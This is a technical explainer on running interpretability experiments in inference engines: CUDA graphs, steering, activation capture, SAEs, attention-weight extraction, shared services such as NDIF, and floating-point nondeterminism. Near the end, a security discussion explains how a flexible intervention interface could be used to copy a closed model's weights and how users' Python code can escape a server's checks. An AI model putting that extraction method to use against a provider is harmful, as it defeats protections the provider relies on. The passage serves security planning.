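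A PyTorch hook is Python code, so it runs during capture but not during replay. What follows depends on the hook:

- The capture hook shown earlier calls `.cpu()`, which makes the CPU wait for the GPU. A graph can't contain such operations, as NVIDIA's *Capture Failures* explains, so the capture fails with an error.
- The steering hook checks which requests in the batch want steering. At startup the engine captures a made-up batch in which none do, so the hook adds nothing and the graph records no addition. Every later answer comes out unsteered, without an error.
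- A hook that adds its vector to every row does leave an addition in the graph, which then steers every request until the engine restarts.

A hook attached after startup never runs on passes that replay a graph. Tools built on PyTorch hooks, including vLLM-Lens, therefore need the graphs switched off.

Graphs also fix the tensors' shapes and memory addresses. The engine captures graphs for a set of batch sizes and pads each live batch to the next size up. If 13 requests use the graph for 16, three rows of every activation are padding. Because the addresses are fixed, if a steering vector goes out of scope in Python and PyTorch frees its memory, the graph still reads from the old address, which by then may hold other data. NVIDIA's *Memory Issues* lists corrupted outputs and crashes among the results.

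### Why decode suffers most

During decode, each kernel has very little work to do. When Llama-3.1-8B runs on two A100 GPUs, each GPU reads 8 GB of weights per pass at about 2 TB per second, which takes 4 milliseconds. Each of the model's 32 layers needs about 12 kernels, or 384 in total. If Python takes 25 microseconds to launch each one, the launches take 9.6 milliseconds, and the GPUs are idle for more than half of that time. A hook that runs five small operations in every layer adds another 4 milliseconds, even though the GPU could do the arithmetic in a small fraction of that time.

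Prefilling 8,192 tokens needs the same number of kernel launches but keeps the two GPUs busy for about a third of a second. The CPU can therefore queue kernels far ahead, and launching them adds little to the total time.

This difference shrinks as GPUs get faster. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) timed the prefill of single requests to gpt-oss-120b on four of NVIDIA's newer GB300 GPUs. A full CUDA graph was 1.93 times as fast as eager mode. The advantage stayed the same over a 32-fold range of prompt lengths, which suggests that launch overhead is the cause.

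Prefill is harder to record as a CUDA graph than decode because both the number of tokens and the number of requests vary. Engines therefore often split prefill into several graphs and run the parts that are hard to record, mainly attention, from Python in between. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* explains that the engine chooses between full and piecewise graphs based on the contents of the batch. According to an answer in the forum thread *Question about full cudagraph of FlashAttention-v2*, the default is full graphs for pure decode and piecewise graphs for batches that include prefill. Instrumentation inside the attention step could therefore work while the engine processes a prompt and stop working once every request in the batch is decoding.

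SGLang's "breakable" graphs let developers choose where Python runs by marking a function. During capture, the engine ends the current graph before the marked function, runs the function normally and starts a new graph afterwards. On each replay, the function runs again in Python, and SGLang copies its result to the fixed address that the next graph reads from. The marked function is a convenient place for a researcher's code, but each break brings back some launch overhead. In the gpt-oss-120b test, breakable graphs were 1.70 times as fast as eager mode, compared with 1.93 for a full graph.

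### Compilers and fused kernels

Even in eager mode, the tensor a researcher wants may never reach GPU memory. In Llama's MLP, for example, separate kernels for the nonlinear function and the multiplication after it would write 14,336 numbers per token to memory and read them back. A fused kernel does both steps and keeps the intermediate result on the chip, so only the product reaches memory.

Engines include hand-written fused kernels for common cases, and compilers such as PyTorch's `torch.compile` generate others. The compiler traces the model's Python code into a list of operations and merges neighbouring ones where it can. A Python callback between operations interrupts this and, according to Yu and colleagues, forces the engine to use slower execution paths.

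A capture operation that the compiler can handle avoids the callback but still prevents the compiler from fusing the operations on either side, because the tensor has to exist in memory at that point. Reading a value that the engine writes to memory anyway, such as the MLP's output, adds much less overhead than reading one from the middle of a fused kernel.

### Recording the experiment in the graph

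Adding the capture or steering operation to the model before the engine records its graphs solves this. The operation then runs on every replay, and Python code controls it by changing the contents of fixed buffers between passes. The example below steers request C, which occupies rows 6 to 9 of the earlier batch.

```python
# Before the engine records its graphs
strength = torch.zeros(max_rows, 1, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device="cuda")
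vector = torch.zeros(4096, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device="cuda")

# In the layer's forward method, so that the graph records it
mlp_out = mlp_out + strength[:mlp_out.shape[0]] * vector

# In ordinary Python, before each replay
vector.copy_(polite_direction)
strength.zero_()
strength[6:10] = 5.0
```

The recorded operation is always the same addition. Rows with a strength of zero, including the padding, don't change. When C moves to another row on the next pass, the software refills `strength` without changing the graph. To give each request its own vector, the software can keep a table of vectors on the GPU and refill a list of row numbers.

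The update has to go into the existing tensor, as `copy_` does here. Writing `vector = polite_direction` would only make the Python name point to a new tensor, and the graph would keep reading the old one.

Conditions also have to be written differently, because a Python `if` runs only during capture. The recorded code can instead compute a 1 or a 0 for each row and multiply the steering strength by it. CUDA has supported conditional branches inside graphs since version 12.3, but NVIDIA's *Handling Dynamic Patterns* notes that PyTorch 2.9 doesn't make them available from Python.

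A copy operation recorded in the graph captures activations by writing them to a buffer. In DMI-Lib, the capture library by Yu and colleagues, the CPU writes a new list of requests before each pass, and the recorded operation copies only the rows for those requests.

Yu and colleagues tested how much this design matters on Qwen3-1.7B, with batches of 64 texts. Capture added 5% to the time of a decode step. Replacing the recorded copy with Python callbacks raised that overhead to 64%, about 95% of which came from slower computation rather than moving data. PyTorch forward hooks added 117%.

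Anything that the graph doesn't already contain needs a new capture. According to *OrigaMI*, restarting vLLM takes 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B, and about 70% of that time is spent capturing graphs. Very large models can take much longer. Liu and colleagues measured ten minutes to initialise Qwen3-235B before they found a way to save and reload the graphs. These delays are acceptable for a probe that runs for months, but not for a researcher who rewrites the experiment every few minutes.

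### OrigaMI's compiler and runtime

*OrigaMI*, which researchers at the Technion in Israel published in July 2026 and later revised, turns this technique into a general system on top of vLLM. The researchers first surveyed 20 published methods. Their appendix lists eight that always change activations, seven that only read them, and five that change them if some condition holds. Four of the seven read-only methods need attention weights.

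The survey led them to describe every method by four properties: whether it reads or writes, what triggers it, which layers it uses, and where in the layer it acts. Developers specify these in a short Python program, and the compiler does the rest:

1. It looks up each requested location in vLLM's model code and inserts a call to a GPU kernel there. The library has 15 kernels, and developers can add their own.
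2. It gives each program its own working memory on the GPU. In the conditional refusal example, the kernel that runs the test stores a yes or no for every token, and the later steering kernels read it. Nothing has to go to the CPU in between.
3. It checks that every kernel has the arguments it needs and that each condition comes from an earlier layer than the change it controls.
4. vLLM then starts and records its graphs with the added kernels inside.

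While the server runs, a bitmask with one bit for each pair of request and program selects which programs apply to each request. The software refills the bitmask before each pass. If only some requests need a kernel, it still launches but acts only on those requests' rows.

When no request needs a program, the operator can use CUDA's driver to switch off that program's nodes in the recorded graphs, so the GPU skips those kernels. The paper says this takes microseconds, although its claim of a thousandfold advantage over a restart would imply closer to 28 milliseconds. Either is short enough to fit between two passes. In a test with six programs, throughput rose from 6,815 to 7,435 tokens per second as the developers switched them off one by one, and it matched ordinary vLLM once all six were off.

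### What OrigaMI costs

The developers used vLLM 0.11.1 and A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. Mistral Large ran on eight GPUs and the others on two. Each test sent 250 prompts at once, with 512 input tokens and 128 output tokens per prompt. Where a model had no published steering vector, they used a random one, which takes the same amount of computation.

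Throughput fell by an average of 1.84% across nine programs. Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some programs than without them, which the developers attribute to a change in memory alignment. Differences of about 1% may therefore have little to do with the added work.

Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased inter-token latency, the average wait between tokens, by 1.2% in vLLM, 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. If a token normally takes 10 milliseconds, it would take 10.1, 25.4 and 54.3 milliseconds respectively. TransformerLens isn't an inference engine, so the gap also includes everything else that vLLM does to serve many requests quickly, and the developers ran it only once.

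EasySteer gives a cleaner comparison because it runs on vLLM and has three modes. Its Python code runs at every steered layer in eager mode, and between segments of a CUDA graph in split mode. The in-graph mode includes the addition in the graph. The table shows *OrigaMI*'s measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, though the tests in its rows didn't all use the same steering methods.

| How the steering runs | What it supports | Increase in inter-token latency |
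|---|---|---|
| EasySteer, eager | All of EasySteer's methods | 148% to 510% |
| EasySteer, split graph | Interventions too complex for in-graph mode | Up to 68% |
| EasySteer, in graph | Adding a single vector | Close to OrigaMI |
| OrigaMI, in graph | Reads, writes and conditions with GPU kernels prepared in advance | At most 8% |

EasySteer's in-graph mode performs about as well as *OrigaMI* where it applies, so the gain comes from recording the operation in the graph, whichever system does it. OrigaMI's advantage is that it can also include probes, conditions and changes to expert routing in the graph, and operators can switch them on and off without a restart.

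Besides the prefix-cache conflict described earlier, the prototype has several restrictions. Someone has to choose the insertion points by hand for every new architecture. The prototype doesn't stop one program from accessing another's memory or check that a developer's own kernel is safe to record, which matters on a server shared by several teams. A program that reads a value inside a fused kernel splits that kernel, and the prototype can't restore the fused version while the program is off. The prototype's developers produced all the performance results, using models far smaller than Kimi K2.

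### SAEs are still expensive

Recording an SAE in the graph removes the launch overhead but not the arithmetic. A 131,072-feature SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 537 million encoder weights (4,096 × 131,072), the equivalent of two and a half of the model's own layers. Five such encoders increase the weights that the GPU must read during decode by about a third.

In *OrigaMI*'s tests, running an SAE on one layer raised inter-token latency by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model. Running SAEs on five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8% and cut throughput by up to 29.9%.

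Part of the loss occurs because the SAEs' weights take up memory that the KV cache could use. Five SAEs for Llama-3.1-70B took 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Switching off the SAEs' kernels does not free this memory, and the software can't simply reassign it to the cache, because the recorded graphs use fixed addresses for both the SAEs and the cache.

OrigaMI keeps those addresses and changes the physical memory behind them. At startup, it reserves extra addresses at the end of each layer's KV cache, with no physical memory attached. When an operator switches off the SAEs, OrigaMI copies their weights to the CPU and attaches the freed GPU memory to the spare addresses. To bring the SAEs back, it interrupts the newest requests until enough memory is free, moves the remaining cache blocks together and restores the weights to their old addresses.

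The developers tested this on Llama-3.1-70B with requests of 6,000 tokens in and 6,000 out. Switching off the kernels raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning the memory raised it by another 20%. The cache grew from about 20,000 blocks to 30,000, roughly as expected, since 11.5 GB holds about 8,800 blocks of 16 tokens. The engine could then run about 50 requests at once instead of 35. Bringing the SAEs back interrupted 15 requests, whereas a simpler method would have interrupted all of them.

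A service that needs SAEs on every request gains nothing from this. It could instead use a probe for routine monitoring and turn on the SAEs when an operator wants a closer look.

### Why FlashAttention never has the final weights

Attention weights need a special solution, because the engine's attention kernel never computes their final values. For one query, the weight of key *c* is:

weight of c = e^(s_c) / [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N)]

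Here *s* is a key's score before the softmax. The denominator depends on the scores of all *N* keys, so standard attention stores them until the sum is complete.

FlashAttention works through the keys in blocks. For each block, it computes the scores, adds their exponentials to a running sum, and adds each exponential times its value vector to a running output. To keep the exponentials from getting too large, it first subtracts the highest score so far from each score. If a later block contains a higher score, FlashAttention rescales the running sum and output. After the last block, it divides the output by the sum.

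By then, the kernel has already discarded the individual scores. Recomputing the weights from saved queries and keys repeats much of the work.

### FlashInspect's threshold

Many methods need only the largest attention weights. FlashInspect, the modified attention kernel in *OrigaMI*, returns those at or above a threshold τ. After each block, it divides each key's exponential by the sum so far and keeps the key as a candidate if this provisional weight is at least τ. Once the full sum is known, a second kernel computes the candidates' final weights and removes those below τ.

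The table shows four keys in two blocks, with a threshold of 0.01. Keys 1 and 2 are in the first block.

| Key | Score | Weight after block 1 | Final weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.046 | Returned |
| 2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.006 | Candidate, then removed |
| 3 | 5 | – | 0.930 | Returned |
| 4 | 1 | – | 0.017 | Returned |

The provisional weight can only fall, because each new key adds a positive number to the denominator. Any key whose final weight is above the threshold was therefore also above the threshold when the kernel first tested it, so the candidates include every weight that should be returned.

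The weights for one query add up to 1, so at most 1/τ of them can reach the threshold τ. For a prompt of 16,384 tokens and a threshold of 0.01, the output has at most 16,384 × 100, or 1.6 million, entries per head and layer, compared with 16,384², or 268 million, in the full matrix. The saving in bytes is smaller because each entry must also record its position. At 8 bytes per entry, the output takes at most 13 MB, against 537 MB for a full matrix in 16-bit precision.

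The list of candidates can be much longer than the output. A head whose scores rise steadily along the prompt keeps producing keys that look important at first and later fall below the threshold. The developers reserve 16 times as much space for candidates as for the output, up to 26 million entries per head if the whole prompt goes through in one pass. If the space runs out, FlashInspect may lose weights above the threshold, but it marks that request's output as incomplete. The space never ran out in their tests.

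With 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers on Llama-3.1-8B, FlashInspect raised inter-token latency by 4.9% and reduced throughput by 5.2%. Recomputing the attention weights raised inter-token latency by 22.7% and reduced throughput by 19.9%.

The threshold suits a search for heads that focus on a few tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 16,384 tokens gives each a weight of 0.00006, so FlashInspect returns no weights for it. Adding up the returned weights shows how much attention is missing from the output, but not which tokens received it. The current kernel also can't return all the weights for chosen positions, which some of the surveyed methods need.

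### vLLM Hook before and after the change

IBM's plugin vLLM Hook avoids the full attention matrix more simply. Its prompt-injection detector measures how much attention certain heads pay to the original instruction when the model is about to answer. This needs only the last token's query, so a 16,384-token prompt requires computing 16,384 dot products per head instead of 268 million. The plugin saves the query and keys for selected heads (41 in its example for IBM's Granite model) and computes the attention weights after the forward pass.

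Version 0 of the plugin used Python hooks in eager mode. In a test by IBM, a run with Granite took 1.060 seconds without attack detection and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of 1%. Asking the model itself to look for an attack took 1.153 seconds, 9% longer than the run without detection. Steering the small model Phi-3-mini took 2.7 seconds in vLLM Hook and 25 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers.

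Yu and colleagues got very different results for the same version. At one request per second, the median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 for ordinary vLLM, and later tokens took five to eight times as long. They saved the hidden states of every layer throughout each answer, and the hooks paused the model until each copy to the CPU finished. IBM's detector reads only one position of the prompt, so the time it adds is negligible in a run of about a second. It's also unclear from IBM's slides whether the runs without detection used CUDA graphs. If they didn't, the 1% figure leaves out the slowdown from eager mode.

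*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin that puts capture and steering operations into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. Its three built-in components save hidden states, save queries and keys, and steer the model. When the server starts, the plugin allocates a fixed capture buffer for each layer. Before each pass, it works out which rows belong to which request, and after the pass it empties the buffers. Each request can specify its own layers, steering vector and strength. Researchers who need other code can still install Python hooks, but these work only in eager mode.

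The November 2026 report gives no measurements, only a promise of "small decoding overhead". Figures from OrigaMI and DMI-Lib suggest that an overhead of a few percent is realistic for steering or reading a few layers. The plugin is best tested against vLLM with CUDA graphs enabled, because a comparison in eager mode would hide most of the slowdown.

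## How can researchers share a model too large to run themselves?

The tools described so far all need a copy of the model on GPUs that the researcher controls. The weights of Llama-3.1-405B take 810 GB in 16-bit precision, so they don't fit on ten 80 GB GPUs. Yet many experiments use such hardware only in short bursts. A researcher might run a patch for a few seconds and then study the plot for ten minutes. One loaded copy could therefore serve many people, provided the software keeps their experiments from interfering with each other.

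### Which models do researchers study?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far interpretability research lags behind the best models. They took 184 papers from the survey by Ferrando and colleagues and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model each paper studied. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. Only a small group used models that scored 70% or more.

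Much better open models were available by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure hold researchers back. Their count can't prove this, since some researchers choose GPT-2 to compare their results with earlier work, or because testing every component takes thousands of passes on any hardware.

The count also stops in 2024, and its 40% line is now too low to identify small models. Llama-3.1-8B scores above 65%, so a repeat of the survey would find fewer papers below the line even if researchers still preferred small models. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they often do. Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Koriagin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B in one of their main SAE experiments. The work on trillion-parameter models described earlier came from Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute,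 which had large machines of their own. A new count would be more informative if it compared each model with the best open model of its year.

### Where does the experiment run?

A university cluster usually gives each researcher whole machines for a fixed time. The researcher has to load the weights, split the model across GPUs and adapt the experiment to that setup. Three other systems remove some of this work and differ mainly in where they run the researcher's code.

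Anthropic built Garçon for its own staff. A researcher starts a server by giving a name and a model's location, and the software calculates how many GPUs to use. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes named "probe points" inside the model, much like the hook points in TransformerLens. The researcher writes a Python function for one of these points and sends it to the server. The function can save data, change the tensor or both. Each GPU has its own process. The processes run every request in step, and the first one collects the results.

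Running the function next to the model lets the server shrink the data before sending it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of finding the tokens that activate each neuron most strongly across millions of texts. Their function keeps a running top ten for each neuron and discards everything else. For Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons, these lists take about 37 MB at 8 bytes per entry, however much text the model processes. The full neuron activations would take 918 GB for every million tokens.

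Accounts of Garçon differ on whether users can share one copy of a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that each user needs a separate copy, because Garçon runs arbitrary code, which makes sharing unsafe. Elhage and colleagues say that several users may share a server, which stores each connection's saved data separately. The accounts are consistent if the users sharing a server are colleagues who trust each other. Separate storage keeps their data from getting mixed up, but it doesn't stop one person's faulty function from crashing the shared process.

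Petals takes the opposite approach and runs the researcher's code on their own computer. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, different contributors run a swarm of servers, each holding some of the model's layers. The researcher's computer sends in token embeddings and receives the final hidden states. To edit the residual stream after layer 16, the researcher's computer has to receive it from the swarm, change it and send it back for the remaining layers. Nobody else has to run the researcher's code, but large tensors cross the internet in the middle of a forward pass.

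Researchers can share a large model through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Northeastern University developed with US government funding. NDIF keeps models loaded on its own GPUs, runs each user's code there and returns only the values the user asked to save.

| System | Where the code runs | What crosses the network | Who shares the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved machines | The researcher's GPUs | The weights, once | Nobody |
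| Garçon | The model's server | Code and saved values | Colleagues on the same server |
| Petals | The user's computer | Hidden states, out and back for every change | Users of the swarm |
| NDIF | NDIF's GPUs | The experiment and saved values | Registered users |

### Following one NDIF request

The code below runs the three-neuron experiment remotely, written for the current NNsight release. `lie` and `truth` are token IDs.

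```python
lm = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    logits = lm.output.logits[0, -1]
    score = (logits[lie] - logits[truth]).save()
```

Apart from a free API key, `remote=True` is the only difference from a local run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happened to such a request in the published version of the system:

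1. NNsight downloads a "meta" version of the model from Hugging Face. This contains the structure and the module names but no weights, so it fits on a laptop.
2. When Python leaves the `with` block, NNsight converts the experiment into a JSON file and sends it to NDIF's front-end server.
3. A router passes the request to the first of the processes that hold the requested model. For a very large model, tensor parallelism splits the weights among many of these processes, called shards.
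4. The first shard sends the whole experiment to all the others. Each one runs it during the forward pass on its own slice of the model.
5. The first shard gathers the saved values, puts them in a store on the front-end server and notifies the user's computer over an open connection.
6. NNsight downloads the values, and `score` becomes an ordinary number in the user's program.

Every shard needs the full experiment because each shard has its own copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens steers on every GPU for the same reason.

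Researchers usually write and test their code on a small local model before sending it to a large one. This catches many errors, but not differences in what the modules return. According to NDIF, a GPT-2 layer returned a tuple in NNsight 0.6.2 but returns a plain tensor in version 0.8.4 (November 2026). An old script that uses `output[0]` for such a layer now selects the first prompt in the batch. The library's `scan()` function reports tensor shapes without running the full model, so researchers can quickly check them before submitting a job.

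### How much data comes home

A service that runs the code next to the model saves no transfer time if the user then downloads every activation. The table shows how long the downloads would take for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each on Llama-3.1-8B. It assumes 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

| What the user saves | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
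| Residual stream, all 32 layers, every token | 131 GB | 36 minutes |
| Residual stream, one layer, every token | 4.1 GB | 68 seconds |
| All logits at the last token | 256 MB | 4 seconds |
| Residual stream, one layer, last token | 8.2 MB | 0.14 seconds |
| One logit difference per prompt | 4 KB | Under a millisecond |

The code above subtracts the logits before calling `save()` for the reason given in the last row. Saving `lm.output` and subtracting locally would give the same answer, but the server would send back 128,000 logits for every token in each prompt.

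If a user saves the Italian prompt's activations in one request and sends them back in the next to patch them in, the activations cross the network twice. NNsight's sessions avoid this by grouping several traces. In NDIF's example, a later trace uses a value from an earlier one, so in a remote session the value can stay on the server.

The same arithmetic makes downloading activations impractical for some uses. Training an SAE on a billion tokens would require a 38-hour download, even for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The alternative is to train on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that an experiment can include weight updates and a training loop. This works well for a small probe, which may need only a few seconds of training, but a long SAE run would occupy a model that other people are waiting to use.

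### The speed tests

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with NNsight on a reserved machine. They used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and patched one batch of 32 sentences. On the reserved machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so its setup time was negligible, but communication added a roughly constant delay to each patching request. The researchers report that NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

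The remote advantage presumably comes from skipping the model load, since both setups used the same kind of hardware and a fixed delay can only make the patching itself slower. That threshold may therefore not hold for a researcher who loads a model once and keeps it in memory all afternoon. In the earlier library comparison, NNsight took 6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B. If each remote request adds one second, a local user makes up the loading time after six requests. A 70-billion-parameter model would take perhaps 50 seconds to load if loading time kept growing in proportion to size, so the local user would break even after about 50 requests. The comparison is irrelevant to someone who can't get the GPUs to run the model locally.

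The researchers compared NDIF with Petals by running a private copy of each service on one A6000 GPU, with a 60 MB/s network between client and server. The two were about equally fast for ordinary inference. For a fair comparison, the researchers had NDIF return the final hidden states, as Petals does, although it could have returned just the next token. NDIF was much faster for activation patching, because Petals had to send hidden states to the client and back.

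The gap depends on how much data the experiment transfers. In a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for 32 sentences of 20 tokens take up about 5 MB per layer and transfer in 0.09 seconds each way. With the 1,000 longer prompts from the table, changing one layer would take more than two minutes of transfer there and back. A study that patched all 32 layers in separate runs would repeat this 32 times. A public swarm would also have delays between contributors' machines, which a test on one GPU doesn't measure.

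### Keeping strangers' experiments apart

NDIF needs stronger protection than a tool for colleagues, because its users don't know each other. In the published design, much of that protection comes from the user's intervention graph, which NDIF joins to the model's graph for one request without changing the model's own graph. A steering vector therefore can't remain attached and affect the next user, as a forgotten PyTorch hook can. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, users also work with a copy of the model's parameters and can't access the originals directly, so an experiment that edits weights leaves the shared ones intact.

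A JSON graph is also fairly easy to inspect, because it lists each operation, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, with its inputs. A server can check that list against the operations it allows and reject a request before any of it runs. The format has no operation for opening a file or contacting another computer unless someone adds one. The service still needs limits on memory, running time and output, because a request made only of allowed operations could save every layer's activations for thousands of long prompts and fill the shared GPU's memory.

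Later versions of NNsight gave up some of this simplicity. They run the experiment as real Python, so a remote request has to carry code instead of a fixed list of operations. This makes security harder for NDIF, which now has to run strangers' Python, much as Garçon runs its users' functions. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues said that running users' functions was why Garçon's users couldn't safely share a model.

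Blocking dangerous code in Python is difficult. A server can search users' code for forbidden imports and names, but Python objects contain links to other objects, so a program can start from even an empty tuple and follow these links to classes that the server has loaded for other purposes. Running each user's code in a separate, locked-down process is safer but slower, because the code needs live tensors from inside the model and every read or change then requires communication between processes. NDIF's package descriptions for versions 0.6.2 and 0.8.4 don't specify which restrictions the service applies, so an institution that plans to run its own server for outside users would need to find this out first.

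Sharing one forward pass between users also requires keeping their activations separate. When NNsight batches several prompts, each block of code can normally access only its own prompt's rows. In version 0.6.2, however, NDIF explains that a block without a prompt works on the whole batch. This is convenient within one person's experiment, but a service that merged two people's requests into the same batch would have to restrict such a block to its owner's rows. Otherwise, one user could read and change the other's activations.

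Running requests one at a time avoids that risk but creates a queue. Patching 32 sentences in Llama-3.1-8B takes about a third of a second, so the tenth person in line waits only three seconds, but if someone submits a half-hour training loop, everyone behind them waits half an hour. Merging requests into one batch doesn't fully solve this, because the forward pass has to stop while each user's code runs. A slow calculation after layer 16 would hold up every other request in the batch.

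Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say NDIF can allocate resources as demand changes. That helps with a small model, but a second copy of Llama-3.1-405B needs another 810 GB of GPU memory. A simpler way to keep short experiments quick would be to limit the time each request can take and reserve separate copies for long jobs.

### What NDIF offers

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputing system at the University of Illinois, and uses its H200 and A40 GPUs. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task can take only a fraction of a second, whereas traditional clusters allocate computing in much larger blocks. People who don't want to write code can use Workbench, a web application that runs experiments on the same models.

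NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. It doesn't specify whether these include the full 671-billion-parameter R1 or only smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Both pages are undated, so researchers should check the live list on NDIF's status page before planning a study.

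Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and the first R1 in January 2025, so the largest models these pages name are well behind the best open models of late 2026. The free service has not closed the gap that its creators measured. Memory is part of the limit, since eight H200s have about 1.1 TB, enough for one copy of Llama-3.1-405B in 16-bit precision but not for two models of that size.

Loading models on request makes better use of the same GPUs. NDIF (2025) invited researchers to test "hot-swapping" that autumn and announced that users would later be able to deploy any model from Hugging Face. Its front page now offers deployment on demand, including for checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. Studies of how a mechanism forms may need dozens of checkpoints of one model, which nobody else wants to keep loaded. The first user to request a model that isn't loaded has to wait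 for it to load, so that request loses the speed advantage of preloading.

Access also depends on where a researcher works. According to its FAQ, NDIF offers computing resources to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, so a European group with an American co-author could qualify. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation of a separate library for training probes, says that NDIF accepts only people based in the United States, but NDIF's FAQ is the better guide. Groups with no US affiliation or collaborator can still use the software, because both NNsight and NDIF's server code are open source. A national laboratory or a group of universities could run the service on its own machines and choose its own models.

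### The internals of closed models

None of this gives researchers access to the internals of a model whose developer keeps the weights private. NDIF describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black-box services, where users send inputs and receive outputs but can't observe or change the computation in between. Outsiders can't run the three-neuron experiment or trace a circuit through these services.

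Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer an interface like theirs without giving up secrecy, because researchers would send experiments to the model instead of downloading its weights. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* makes the policy case, arguing that closed models concentrate knowledge and power in a few companies, while open release leaves nobody accountable for harm. Structured access would let researchers examine a model without taking custody of it.

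A serious technical objection is that an interface as flexible as NNsight can reveal the weights even if users can't read them directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the MLP's narrowing matrix has 14,336 columns of 4,096 numbers. If a user sets the matrix's input to 1 at neuron 394 and zero everywhere else, the output is exactly column 394. Doing this for a different neuron at each of 14,336 token positions returns the whole matrix, which is 117 MB and takes about two seconds to download at 60 MB/s. The same method works on the other matrices, and the entire model would take under five minutes. This does no harm when anyone can already download the weights, but a company that wants to keep them secret could not allow it.

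Limits on the output make such copying much harder. If each request could return only one number, copying that single matrix would take 58.7 million requests. A company could also limit most researchers to a few operations, such as scoring a probe or adding a vector within a fixed range of strengths, and give broader access only to those it has vetted. These restrictions would rule out many exploratory experiments, but an auditor could still test whether a particular probe works or whether steering along a direction changes the model's behaviour.

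The basic machinery already exists. According to Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic's staff used Garçon for essentially all of their interpretability work by the end of 2021, and its server took only about 1,000 lines of code on top of the company's existing systems. A company willing to let outsiders inspect its models through such a tool would also need to isolate users from one another and limit what they can extract.

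## How can a team check that an instrumented run matches the real model?

An instrumented run can finish without an error and still produce wrong activations. It can fail in three ways:

- The tool changes the computation when it should only read. DMI-Lib did this on a small scale, because saving queries and keys in 16-bit precision altered the output of Qwen3-0.6B.
- The tool reads a different tensor from the one the researcher meant, such as the MLP's output in place of the residual stream.
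- Two backends, such as Transformers and vLLM, compute different values for the same input.

Small differences are normal because backends round their results at different points. To recognise a bug, a team has to know how large a harmless difference can be.

### Why the other requests in a batch matter

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each result rounds down, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs usually keep running sums at higher precision, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

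Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish doesn't affect the order in which a forward pass adds their results. A common explanation for differences between runs is that it does. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time, and an engine that receives exactly the same set of requests also gives exactly the same outputs.

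The set of requests in each batch varies. With a large batch, each core can add up whole rows by itself. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. In one demonstration, the GPU multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. This case is extreme because large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, but the cause is the same in a language model.

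Caching has a similar effect on attention. Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, and a prompt has 80 keys in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 keys fill four blocks, so the kernel adds the terms in a different order.

Tensor parallelism also changes the order of additions, because each GPU rounds its own partial sum before the all-reduce. Backward passes can differ even between identical runs. Thinking Machines Lab notes that FlashAttention's backward kernel often adds results in the order in which cores finish, so repeating an attribution-patching run may give slightly different gradients.

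### How a rounding error changes the answer

Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If rounding earlier in the model moves a logit from 20.06 to 20.07, the stored value jumps from 20 to 20.125. When two tokens are nearly tied, that jump is enough to change which one the model picks, and the model then predicts every later token from different preceding text.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most likely token. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct versions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A difference between one steered answer and one unsteered answer is therefore weak evidence that the steering had any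 effect.

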